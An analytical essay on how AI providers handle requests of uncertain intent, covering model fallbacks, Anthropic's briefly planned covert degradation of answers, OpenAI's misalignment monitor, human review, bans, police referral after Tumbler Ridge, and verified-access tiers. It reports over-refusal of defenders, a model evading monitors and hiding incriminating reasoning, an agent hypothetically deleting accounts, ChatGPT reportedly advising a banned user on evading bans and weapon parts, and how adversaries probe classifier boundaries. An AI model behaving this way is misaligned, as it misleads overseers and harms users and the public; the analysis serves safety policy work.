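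In another exercise, which came closer to the danger, six biologists each worked with a specialist in language models and used Mythos 5 to design a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams with generalist biologists outperformed all three teams with plant-disease specialists, which suggests that the model made up for missing expertise. But every team used Mythos 5, so to support the capability-gap argument, an assessor would need to repeat the exercise with Opus 5 and see whether the generalists still did as well.

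Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. Because it is uncertain how much ability is dangerous, the weaker model, Opus 5, can be clearly less capable than Fable 5 and still be closer to the threshold than Anthropic thinks.

Brettin and colleagues distinguish minimal risk from safety, and the distinction applies here. Switching to a weaker model reduces risk compared with letting Fable 5 answer, but establishing that the result is safe requires a separate assessment of the weaker model.

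### The cost to experts

People who need the strongest model for work that looks dangerous lose the most. A pupil who asks about cell division and gets an answer from Opus 5 may not notice the difference, but a virologist may be working on problems that only Fable 5 can solve. Anthropic advises against using Fable 5 and 5.1 for professional biology research and drug development, and directs some of these users to its verification programmes.

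Independent tests give some idea of the loss. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself on Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents, and 17.6% of those that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The overall pass rate was 22.0%, which implies that about 15% of the tasks went to Opus 4.8. The two groups of tasks may have differed in difficulty, so the five-point gap is only a rough estimate of the loss.

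The same article reports a far larger drop on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%. Weaker answers alone would hardly explain a drop that large. It probably includes questions that got no answer. If so, it measures refusals better than it measures the effect of switching to a weaker model.

The loss also affects work outside the restricted subjects. paddo reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because cybersecurity safeguards triggered on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks "Hello" in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* reports that Mike Famulare, a disease-modelling scientist at the Gates Foundation, complained about conversations switching to the weaker model on the first turn. The classifiers check files and memory, which might explain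 such cases, since a disease modeller's project files are full of words that look suspicious.

A wide capability gap strengthens the safety argument but increases this loss. If Fable improves while Opus 4.8 remains the fallback for cybersecurity, the administrator loses more from each false positive. A better fallback model would reduce the loss but also narrow the gap. Anthropic made this change for biology when it replaced Opus 4.8 with Opus 5, which was defensible only if Opus 5 was still weak enough for the safety argument to hold.

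### Hidden limits on AI research

At launch, Fable 5 treated frontier model development differently from other subjects. Its system card announced limits on help with this work, such as designing specialised chips or building the systems that train large models. The card stated that these safeguards would "not be visible to the user" and that Fable 5 would not hand the request to another model. Anthropic has since replaced the passage, but Willison (2026) preserved it.

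Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less well. Anthropic said it could do this by altering the prompt before the model processed it, adding a steering vector (a set of numbers that shifts the network's internal activity in a chosen direction), or using a small amount of extra training to change the model's behaviour on these requests. The company estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a further assurance that Claude would "still respond helpfully".

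Anthropic limited this help because it feared speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without adequate safeguards, although it was unsure how severe that risk was. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models. It argued that enforcing this rule technically would avoid helping the developers most willing to break it.

The passage gave much less support for secrecy. The most plausible argument for it follows from the last point. A developer willing to break the terms can respond to a visible block by rewording the request or opening another account, but may waste days on a mediocre answer before suspecting anything.

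Honest researchers would waste the same days, and many objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert, who called it "appalling" to lose access for his work in this way. The policy analyst Dean Ball thought "secret sabotage" would strengthen the view that AI companies exaggerate safety concerns to justify monopolies. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, objected that the limits would hold back AI research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

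Lambert developed his objection in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. He accepted that Anthropic had the right to use visible classifiers for cybersecurity and biology, even if they were frustrating, and asked why it did not do the same for AI research. He called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user "categorically misaligned". The inconsistency also made him suspect that the company was protecting its market position.

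Other critics objected to the restriction itself, so making the safeguard visible does not answer their objection. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else, which would advance the frontier and concentrate power.

Anthropic ended the secrecy on 10 June, the day after the launch. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the new policy, under which flagged requests would "visibly fall back to Opus 4.8" and the API would return a reason for each refusal. The company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It revised the system card on 11 June but kept the restriction, adding that it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their chips. It also warned that users might see more false positives while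 it refined the classifiers.

Lambert welcomed the change but thought it did not fully restore trust. A company that has secretly degraded answers will find it hard to prove that it has stopped.

### What users and adversaries learn from a visible switch

An engineer who knows that Opus 4.8 wrote an answer can check it more carefully, send the task elsewhere or report a mistake. Under the hidden limits, an engineer whose training run failed could not tell whether the fault was in the original design or in deliberately weakened advice, and might then build on the bad advice. Similarly, a stopped car switches on its hazard lights so that other people can adjust to it.

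Showing users the switch also helps the provider find its own errors. Users can then report that their request was harmless, and Anthropic asks for such reports to improve its classifiers. If the switch is hidden, the provider loses these reports, and the estimate of 0.03% depends almost entirely on its own measurements.

Suspicion also spreads well beyond the affected requests. In the LessWrong version of *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz imagines that users worry about 3% of queries when Anthropic's limits degrade only 0.03%. He considers this much worse than openly degrading 0.3% of them.

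An adversary learns from the notice too. Each visible switch shows that a particular wording triggered a classifier, and the API reports the category. The adversary can then change a few words at a time to work out where the boundary lies and look for a request that does not trigger the classifier.

Anthropic makes this probing more expensive in some categories. As of September 2026, it charges for requests about biology, frontier model development or the extraction of reasoning even when the classifiers stop them before any output. It chose these categories because it measures few false positives in them. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests stopped before any output, so the administrator doesn't pay for a mistaken block, but an intruder can also test wordings for free, up to the account's request limit.

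Keeping the switch secret would deprive the intruder of that signal, but perhaps not for long, because someone with enough resources could give the model tasks with known solutions and notice when its answers became worse. The fallback doesn't depend much on secrecy. An intruder who knows that Opus 4.8 is answering can still use only Opus 4.8's abilities, so the notice mainly helps them get the next request past the classifier.

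## Asking a person to take over or review

A provider can also bring in a person to decide whether the administrator is honest. Nobody has to decide that when the service passes the administrator's request to a weaker model. UN rules for cars that hand over to a driver specify how the car checks that the driver is ready, how long the driver has to respond, and what happens if the driver doesn't.

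### Ten seconds to take over

At Level 3, the person in the driving seat is the *fallback-ready user*, who may look away from the road but must be able to drive when asked. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers one Level 3 system, which keeps a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h on roads that have a central barrier and no pedestrians or cyclists.

The car checks the driver's readiness throughout the trip. It treats the driver as available only if it has detected at least two different signs of availability in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or an input to the controls. Otherwise it warns the driver immediately. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car must issue a *transition demand*, the formal request to take over. It also issues one if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second.

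When heavy rain starts unexpectedly, the system must tell the driver to take over as soon as it detects the problem. The car shows a visual signal with a sound or vibration, stops any film playing on its own screens, and escalates the warning within four seconds. It keeps driving while it waits and may slow down, but it is generally not allowed to stop. To end automated control, the driver must either have a hand on the wheel while watching the road or mirrors, or actively steer, brake or accelerate.

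If the driver does not respond, the car waits at least ten seconds after the demand before starting a minimal risk manoeuvre, unless there is a severe failure. It switches on its hazard lights, normally brakes at no more than 4 m/s², and stops wherever the risk is lowest under the circumstances. A system that operates above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes to get there. After the manoeuvre, the system switches off, and the driver can reactivate it only after restarting the engine. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* summarises a 2025 supplement and lists changes to the provisions on engine starts and lane changes, but none to the ten-second minimum.

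When a limit such as the end of the motorway is known in advance, the car must leave enough time for both the wait and the stop. At 130 km/h it covers 361 metres in ten seconds and another 163 metres while braking at 4 m/s². The demand therefore has to come at least 524 metres, or about 19 seconds, before the limit.

Whether ten seconds is enough depends on the driver. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles on the subject in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. They measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first conscious input, usually a two-degree turn of the wheel or a 10% press of the brake pedal. An earlier analysis of 520 cases found an average of 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Some drivers take much longer than the average, so a limit based on it would be too short for them.

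A driver who has touched the brake may still not understand the traffic. Many experiments give drivers seven seconds to take over, and one found that drivers still had a poor grasp of the situation after that time. Liang and colleagues used the studies that recommend a time limit to calculate an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and a further 6 seconds before the car reached its limit. The total of 8.65 seconds is just within the regulation's ten seconds. More time does not always help, because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore propose that the car predict how long the driver will need in the current traffic and add a buffer.

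### A remote operator

A Level 4 car may have nobody in the driving seat, but it can call an operator in a control room. In *remote assistance*, the operator gives advice, such as points to steer towards, while the automated system drives. In *remote driving*, the operator steers and brakes in real time.

Both depend on a radio link, which creates a dilemma in Brettin and colleagues' example of a construction site. The car should not need the operator if the site is inside its operational design domain (ODD), but if the site is outside it, the car may be unable to stop safely when the link fails. Backup networks reduce the risk but cannot remove it, because the manufacturer does not control the radio masts or how many other people are using them.

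Braking in a straight line is also inadequate. In an earlier study, several of the same researchers simulated a remotely driven car doing this on an urban road with another vehicle behind it, and judged the manoeuvre unsafe under their assumptions. BSI Flex 1886, a British standard for remote operation, requires the vehicle to be able to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre on its own when the link fails.

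The same principle applies to an AI agent that waits for human approval. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a guide for developers, tells businesses whose agents can take sensitive security actions to "fail closed when review is unavailable", which means the agent must not take an action if nobody is there to review it.

### The user, the business and the provider

A language-model service can ask for help from the user, someone at the business that built the model into its product, or a reviewer who works for the provider, and each knows something the others do not.

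If GPT-6 Astra's misalignment monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action before the agent continues. Suppose an administrator asks Astra to repair the login page, and the monitor pauses the agent when it starts deleting old customer accounts. The administrator is a good person to ask, because they know what the task was and would suffer from the damage. A driver has a similar reason to respond to a transition demand, since they could be hurt in a crash.

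Asking the user for approval is useless when the user's intent is in doubt. An intruder who told Astra to delete the accounts will approve the deletion, just as an administrator with a good reason would. The approval shows that the agent is following instructions, but not that the user had the right to give them.

Even for the agent's own mistakes, the user can review only what the monitor catches. OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. Astra also sometimes succeeded in evading the company's internal monitors when asked to. Too many false alarms could also weaken the user's review, because a user who has approved nine harmless actions may approve the tenth without reading it.

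Through the API, the task stops instead of pausing. The agent may be running inside another company's product, where OpenAI has no screen for asking the user a question. OpenAI's developer guide *Misalignment monitoring* tells the business to keep the records and show the error to the user or whoever is responsible for the task. That person should compare what the agent did with what it was meant to do. OpenAI's help page *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution* suggests building a screen where the end user can do this.

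By then the accounts may already be gone, and stopping the task does not restore them. The API also has no general way to resume a stopped conversation. On some API routes the monitor only sends alerts, and OpenAI lists one route, Chat Completions, that the monitor does not cover at all. In its safety overview, however, OpenAI describes the monitoring as applying to all customer tool use with Astra, so an assessor should check which route a product uses.

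The business is usually best placed to check whether a user is authorized to do what they ask. An employer can look up whether the administrator maintains the login page, and a security firm has its client's contract. OpenAI advises businesses to compare each proposed action with the agreed scope before the agent carries it out, and to hold ambiguous or high-risk changes for human approval. Unlike the monitor's alert, this check happens before any damage is done. But a business may be dishonest or may approve everything to save time, and a person using ChatGPT at home has no business to confirm their authority. In these cases, the provider has to rely on its own reviewers.

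### OpenAI's review procedure

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes how the company reviews users who may be planning violence or otherwise breaking its rules.

OpenAI's procedure begins when a classifier, reasoning model, blocklist or match with known material automatically flags a conversation or account. Trained staff then review the flagged activity, the conversation around it and any pattern of behaviour over time. OpenAI includes human review because automated systems may detect a signal "without fully capturing intent or nuance". The reviewers can dismiss the flag, give it low priority, find a violation or pass the case on.

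Investigators look more deeply into a small number of cases with signs of serious real-world harm. They assess the risk against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The criteria are flexible because someone planning an attack may never mention the target, the means and the timing in a chat.

If OpenAI decides that a user has committed a bannable offence, it aims to revoke access immediately. It notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to other people. Users can appeal, but OpenAI does not specify whether a different person reviews the appeal.

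This arrangement reserves the scarcest expertise for the most serious cases. It also gives the reviewer much more evidence than a classifier has when it checks one prompt, but most of that evidence is still text and behaviour on the same service. A month of questions about one login page could come from the administrator who maintains it or from an intruder targeting it. A letter from the employer would help more than another month of conversations. But the published procedure has no step where reviewers ask the user for evidence before they decide, so the administrator may not have a chance to provide the letter until the appeal.

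### While the review is pending

OpenAI's account of the procedure gives no review times. A driver has to respond within seconds because the car is still moving, but a reviewer can take hours over a request for an exploit without increasing the danger, provided the service withholds the exploit in the meantime.

The longer a review takes, the more it matters what else the service withholds in the meantime. OpenAI may limit access to the API models it rates highest for cybersecurity risk while it reviews suspicious activity. OpenAI's guide mentions a seven-day period and tells customers who need access sooner to contact support. After human review and warnings, OpenAI may restrict only the person concerned, but a business that does not label each user's traffic may lose access entirely.

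Seven days is about 60,000 times as long as the driver's ten seconds. If the administrator is honest, the flaw could stay unfixed for a week, and colleagues who have never asked about an exploit could also lose access to the model.

A narrower restriction would often be enough. The service could withhold exploits, pass other security questions to a weaker model and answer everything else as usual, much like the car that slows down but keeps driving while it waits for the driver to take over. Limiting all access is easier to justify when the user seems to be splitting an attack into harmless-looking requests, because the next request may not look like a security question.

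Some users need help before a reviewer can respond. When a user may be at risk of self-harm, OpenAI has ChatGPT show local crisis resources and encourage the person to contact a professional or someone they trust. Human review supplements this response. OpenAI may notify a parent whose account is linked to a teenager's if the system and reviewers detect possible signs that the teenager is in acute distress.

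### 8,300 hours of reading

The hypothetical service described earlier received 10 million requests and raised about 100,000 alarms, of which 95 were correct. At five minutes per alarm, reviewing them all would take about 8,300 hours. If all the requests arrived in one day, the provider would need more than 1,000 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. With the second automated check from the same example, about 5,100 alarms remain, which 53 people could review in a day.

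Human review is much more practical when alarms are rare. According to AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, OpenAI's monitor checked tens of millions of coding sessions by the company's internal agents over about five months. It sent roughly 1,000 conversations to human reviewers, many of them from deliberate tests. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take about 83 hours. The monitor was looking for misconduct by the model, which leaves a record of the task and the actions, but there is no such record of a user's purpose.

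Reviewers also make mistakes, and with so many false alarms, even a low error rate means they confirm many harmless requests as malicious. Suppose they confirm 90% of the true alarms and wrongly confirm 10% of the false ones. Of the original 100,000 alarms, they would confirm about 86 malicious requests and 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of the confirmed cases would be malicious. For half of the confirmed cases to be malicious, reviewers could wrongly confirm only about one in 1,170 false alarms.

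People probably cannot judge intent from text that accurately. Even the annotators for *OpenSafeIntent*, who could read the whole answer, disagreed about how harmful it was. A reviewer has to infer a purpose that the user may never have written down. OpenAI's description of its procedure includes no error rates for its reviewers. Successful appeals would reveal some wrongful bans, but they would not reveal users who were wrongly cleared, because those users have no reason to appeal.

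Human review also reduces users' privacy. In the invented example, reviewers would read about 1,050 harmless requests for every malicious one. Some of the harmless requests would concern the user's health, and the administrator's request would describe an unrepaired flaw in an employer's systems. OpenAI limits its reviewers' access to user information, has them work in secure systems and holds them to confidentiality rules. These measures make a leak less likely, but the reviewers are still strangers reading users' conversations.

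Better review is usually more intrusive. A reviewer who reads a month of the administrator's conversations is more likely to recognise that the administrator is doing an ordinary job than one who reads a single prompt, but will also learn far more about the administrator and the employer. The Level 3 car also monitors its driver closely, but it only has to check that the driver is awake and able to drive, which software can do without anyone watching the video.

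OpenAI has agreed not to retain some business customers' data. It adds blocks on individual requests for these customers, probably because a reviewer would have little to read afterwards. A security firm that chooses this arrangement to protect its clients therefore depends more on the classifier and has less of a record to cite when the classifier is wrong.

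## Restricting or suspending the account

If reviewers or automated checks conclude that a user is probably misusing the service, the provider can restrict or close the user's account. The other fallbacks apply to one request, conversation or task, so an administrator who is refused an exploit can still ask for help with other work. An account restriction also applies to later requests, including some that no classifier would have stopped. It involves more guesswork too, because the provider has to predict what the person will do next.

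According to its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI may monitor an account more closely, move it to a stricter blocking configuration, or prompt the user to apply for trusted access, which gives wider permissions to people whose identity and work OpenAI has verified. It may also withhold the most advanced biology or cybersecurity capabilities and, in more serious cases, suspend or ban the account. If a user seems about to harm other people, OpenAI may notify the police.

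Harsher steps need stronger evidence. On average, a restriction does more good than harm if

p × B > (1 − p) × C

where p is the probability that the user is malicious, B is the harm the restriction prevents if so, and C is the harm it does to an honest user. In the invented service described earlier, nearly 60 harmless requests remained for every malicious one after two automated checks. At those odds, B has to be about 60 times C. Withholding an exploit may pass this test, because an honest administrator loses a few hours and an intruder may lose a way into a company. A month-long ban is less likely to pass, since it could cost an honest security firm far more and an intruder can open another account.

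### A narrower boundary for one account

OpenAI trained Astra with more than one refusal boundary so that the company can be stricter with accounts it assesses as higher risk. Under the stricter cybersecurity boundary, Astra refuses most of the dual-use help that the standard policy allows. There is also a stricter setting for biology, where Astra scored 0.977 for safe answers, but OpenAI did not publish how many harmless requests the model refuses at that setting.

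Restricting an account resembles restricting the operational design domain of a car that keeps driving with reduced capabilities. The user can still work on most things.

The reasons for the restriction are different, though. The car is restricted because of a fault, such as a failed sensor, that its diagnostics can detect, and a mechanic can restore the full domain by replacing the part. Astra has no fault, but is restricted because OpenAI has changed its estimate of the user. There is no equivalent way to show that the estimate was wrong. An invitation to apply for trusted access comes closest, but an honest user may not qualify.

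The user may also not know about the restriction. OpenAI's list of enforcement steps does not include a notice that an account has moved to a stricter boundary. An administrator whose routine questions are suddenly refused might blame a change to the model and never appeal. An unannounced restriction is less deceptive than Anthropic's abandoned plan to weaken some answers secretly, because the user can see each refusal, though not the reason for it.

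A narrower boundary also leads honest users to reword more requests, which the monitoring system may count against them. A provider can reduce this effect by counting only requests that would have raised an alarm under the standard boundary.

### The thresholds for a ban and a police referral

OpenAI considers the severity of a violation, any earlier violations and its legal obligations when it chooses a penalty, according to its *Transparency & content moderation*. A ban can extend to the person's other accounts, and OpenAI tries to stop banned users from opening new ones.

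The threshold for referring a user to the police is higher than the one for removing an account. AM 920 The Answer's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* describes it as an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. A user can therefore lose an account for breaking the rules without being referred to the police. In June 2025, OpenAI judged that a user who later killed eight people should lose their account but did not meet the threshold for referral.

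### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, before taking their own life. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported later that month that OpenAI had banned the suspect's ChatGPT account without telling the police.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, on 26 February to explain how the company had handled the account. According to the letter, an automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether to refer the case to the police. OpenAI banned the account for a policy violation but did not identify "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

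Some employees reportedly disagreed. The Peak's *OpenAI under fire for not reporting Tumbler Ridge shooter*, relaying Wall Street Journal reporting, describes conversations about several scenarios involving gun violence. Some staff thought these showed an intention to commit real violence, and several urged senior leaders to alert the police.

British Columbia makes a similar claim in a lawsuit it filed in San Francisco in September 2026. The province alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended a referral and that the company's leaders rejected the advice (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). No court has tested the allegation.

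The dispute affects what a designer should change. If the reviewers saw no sign of a real plan, OpenAI needed better evidence or judgement during review. If they recognised the danger and managers applied too strict a threshold, detection worked but the company chose the wrong fallback.

The ban did not keep the attacker off ChatGPT. OpenAI had a system for detecting people who return after a ban, but OpenAI learned of a second account only after the attacker's name became public. It then shared the account with the police. In *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026), a spokesman for the Royal Canadian Mounted Police confirmed that OpenAI had contacted the force after the attack.

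O'Leary also wrote that over the preceding months OpenAI had made its referral criteria flexible enough to cover a user who never mentions the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June 2025 if it discovered that account today. The company also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of its automated thresholds.

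O'Leary did not mention re-examining accounts that OpenAI had banned under the old criteria. A provider that lowers its referral threshold should consider re-examining such accounts, at least in the most serious recent cases. Otherwise the new criteria protect people only from users the provider discovers later.

### What happened after the ban

Reporting in September raised a further question about the second account. The American journalist Mark Follman obtained some of the attacker's conversations and describes them in *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (2026). MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) relays the finding that ChatGPT gave advice on avoiding another ban. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes further allegations that the chatbot gave advice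 on 3D-printed weapon accessories and joined in violent fantasies in the months before the attack.

If these reports are right, the person OpenAI judged too dangerous to serve was soon getting help from the same product. The ban may even have removed a safeguard, because OpenAI could have watched the first account closely and set narrower limits on it. A new account not linked to the old one starts without that history.

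A suspension is therefore much less stable than a stopped car. Stopping a car removes most of the risk because the danger comes from the car's movement. After a suspension, the person who poses the danger can still open another account, use another company's model or act without any model. The provider also can no longer see what that person is doing.

Leaving the account open would also have been risky. A provider that keeps serving a possible attacker in order to watch them may fail to catch a harmful answer from the model, and it may not be competent to conduct this surveillance. Banning a user who may be planning violence is still reasonable, but the provider also has to look for new accounts by the same user and decide separately whether to call the police.

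The case doesn't establish that a referral would have prevented the killings. British Columbia argues in its lawsuit that "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy." Officers might have found grounds to act, or they might have spoken to the teenager and left. The outcome would have depended on what the police already knew, what the law allowed them to do and what happened over the next eight months. In motions to dismiss dozens of related claims by victims and families, OpenAI argued that the claims belong in British Columbia because they involve local policing, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation and schools. Although this argument is about where to hold the trial, it also indicates how many other decisions could have affected the result.

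One case cannot show how accurate the new criteria are. This account would meet them, but an assessor also needs to know how many harmless users OpenAI would report under them. To find out, OpenAI would have to count the accounts with similar conversations whose owners never hurt anyone.

### Wrongful bans

Anthropic publishes some of the figures needed to estimate the opposite error.

| Company and period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals |
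|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The number of bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and the share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled. The percentages are approximate because an appeal may concern a ban from the previous period. The bans cover every kind of violation, including use from countries where Anthropic does not offer its service, so many may be unrelated to dangerous requests.

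The 42,000 reversals amount to 0.4% of the bans in the latest period. That would be the error rate only if every wrongly banned user appealed and Anthropic decided every appeal correctly. About 3.5% of banned users appealed. If the other bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 1.2 million bans would be mistakes. This is probably too high, because people with a good explanation are more likely to appeal and operators of spam accounts can simply open new ones. The true figure may lie anywhere between the two estimates, and that range is too wide to judge the policy.

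OpenAI's figures are harder to use. *Trust & transparency* counts government requests for data and reports of child abuse, but gives no total for bans or appeals. The company files separate tables on content moderation in the European Union. The *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that some warnings appear in these tables as suspensions, so the suspension count includes people who never lost access.

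An appeal helps only if the user knows what to answer. OpenAI says it "may" notify users of the details of a penalty and the reasons for it, and may reconsider if they provide further information. An administrator who isn't told the reason might send proof of employment when the penalty was for requests made by someone who had stolen the password. No AI Lockout, an anonymous users' campaign, asks for "a real review, a real reason, and a way back." European law gives users more protection in some cases, including a right to complain to the company and access to out-of-court dispute settlement.

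The delay also matters, as it does for a stopped car, but Anthropic's totals do not show how long users wait for a decision. A mistaken ban is a nuisance if it lasts an hour, but a security firm banned for a month may be unable to finish a contract. A mistaken ban can also affect a user's colleagues. A blog post, *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, cites reports of whole companies losing access to Claude, although it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

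### Police contact over fiction or distress

A mistaken referral to the police can do more harm than a mistaken ban, and successfully appealing the ban does not undo the referral. Officers may come to the person's home, question the family and keep a record. The visit can be dangerous if the officers expect an armed attacker.

Conversations about violence are especially easy to misread because, as OpenAI acknowledges, people discuss it in fictional, historical, political and personal ways. A novelist planning a thriller may specify the target, weapon and time of an attack, while a real attacker may mention none of them. A rule that requires all three therefore misses some attackers and still flags some novelists. OpenAI has dropped this requirement, which helps reviewers find more attackers but gives them less definite evidence.

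Suppose a service has 500 million users, 50 of whom are planning an attack. Its review process finds 45 of them and wrongly refers one in every 100,000 other users to the police. The police receive about 5,000 mistaken referrals and 45 correct ones, or about 111 mistakes for each correct referral. These numbers are invented, but they show how a process that is almost always right about harmless users could still refer mostly harmless people to the police.

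There is a good argument for accepting some mistaken referrals, because the police may know about earlier threats, access to firearms or concerns at a school, which the provider cannot see. They can use this information to correct a guess that the provider could not correct by rereading the same conversations. Referral works best when the police first check existing records and visit only if those records add to the concern.

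People in distress need different treatment. Someone who describes violent thoughts may be asking for help with them, and fear of a police visit could stop that person, and others who hear about the visit, from asking again. In its April 2026 account of community safety, OpenAI announced a feature that would let adults choose a trusted contact to be notified when the user may need support. The contact can respond without treating the user as a suspect, but notifying them is not enough when an attack seems imminent.

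Governments may soon impose stricter rules on AI companies. Q107's *OpenAI's handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions* reports that experts suggest Canada consider requiring AI companies to inform the police in similar cases. In September 2026, British Columbia's attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). Vennavally-Rao's *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (2026) describes the federal government's reaction to Follman's findings.

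A legal duty would take some of the decision away from company managers, who may worry about publicity or cost. But if the law penalises only missed referrals, a company can protect itself by reporting almost everyone it has doubts about. The police would then have to find the real threats among those reports. Publishing the number of voluntary referrals and how many led to police action would help show whether companies were over-reporting. OpenAI's transparency page includes 28 emergency requests from governments for the first half of 2026 but not the number of referrals the company made voluntarily.

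### Verifying the user

Some users can avoid much of this guesswork by proving who they are. OpenAI started its cybersecurity programme in February 2026 for this reason. The programme uses identity and trust to decide who gets more help with requests whose purpose is unclear (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026).

In August, OpenAI expanded a wider programme called Daybreak and divided it into two tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes Daybreak Blue as the starting point for most defenders. This tier provides general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the separate system-level cybersecurity blocks. Daybreak Red adds models trained specially for security research, including GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI controls both tiers through identity checks, account security, monitoring, limits on permitted uses and legal attestations (formal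 statements by the user).

An identity document shows who the administrator is but not whether they maintain the login page, which an employer can confirm. An attestation doesn't prove that the administrator is telling the truth, but it is harder to disown than a claim typed into a chat because it is tied to an identified person who may face consequences for lying. None of these checks shows what the person will do next. A verified employee can still attack a former employer, so OpenAI keeps monitoring verified accounts and blocking the most dangerous requests.

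An intruder can also steal a verified account. Since September 2026, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to have hardware security keys, physical devices that make a stolen password much less useful. This is a sensible response to a new risk, because a verified account is worth more to an intruder than an ordinary one.

OpenAI has a separate biology programme for organisations, and it vets each institution and its intended use before permitting higher-risk answers. This suits a university laboratory better than an independent researcher, who may be equally honest but has no institution to confirm the work.

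Anthropic has verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and has introduced identity checks for some ordinary Claude users. Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* preserves a help page saying that users may have to verify their identity before using certain capabilities. After the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June, about 100 security researchers signed an open letter arguing that the ban took the best models away from defenders without removing any real risk. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* describes Mythos 5's later return to vetted defenders as the template for Daybreak.

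### What each tier permits

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had faced high refusal rates from the leading models. OpenAI's tests measure how much the tiers change refusal rates for the GPT-5.6 models.

| Model and access | Proof-of-concept exploits | Authorized attack simulations | Advanced requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 5% | 8% | 1.5% |
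| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 90% | 66% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | Not given | Not given | 95.0% |

Each figure is the share of tasks or requests that the model completed. The first two columns come from the Astra system card, and the last comes from OpenAI's August announcement. Advanced requests include developing chains of exploits, bypassing authentication and gaining higher privileges on a system.

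Daybreak Blue has a large effect on requests for proof-of-concept exploits and almost none on advanced requests. It removes the separate blocks around Sol, but Sol's training still leads it to refuse the most sensitive work. For Daybreak Red, OpenAI trained a different model to refuse less. The older GPT-5.5-Cyber completed only 57.3% of the advanced requests, so admission to the top tier did not remove all the refusals until OpenAI also changed the model.

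Completion measures a model's permissions more than its skill, so the most permissive model is not always the best one for a defender's work. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits on one benchmark, but worse at finding and reporting flaws, partly because its reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed.

The administrator's request could fall into either tier. Daybreak Blue would probably allow a simple proof that the old flaw existed. But the flaw is in a login page, so a working exploit might count as an authentication bypass, which Sol nearly always refuses even with Blue access. To check one repair, the administrator might then have to apply for Daybreak Red, which OpenAI intends for teams doing advanced security research.

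## Testing whether a fallback is safe when intent is uncertain

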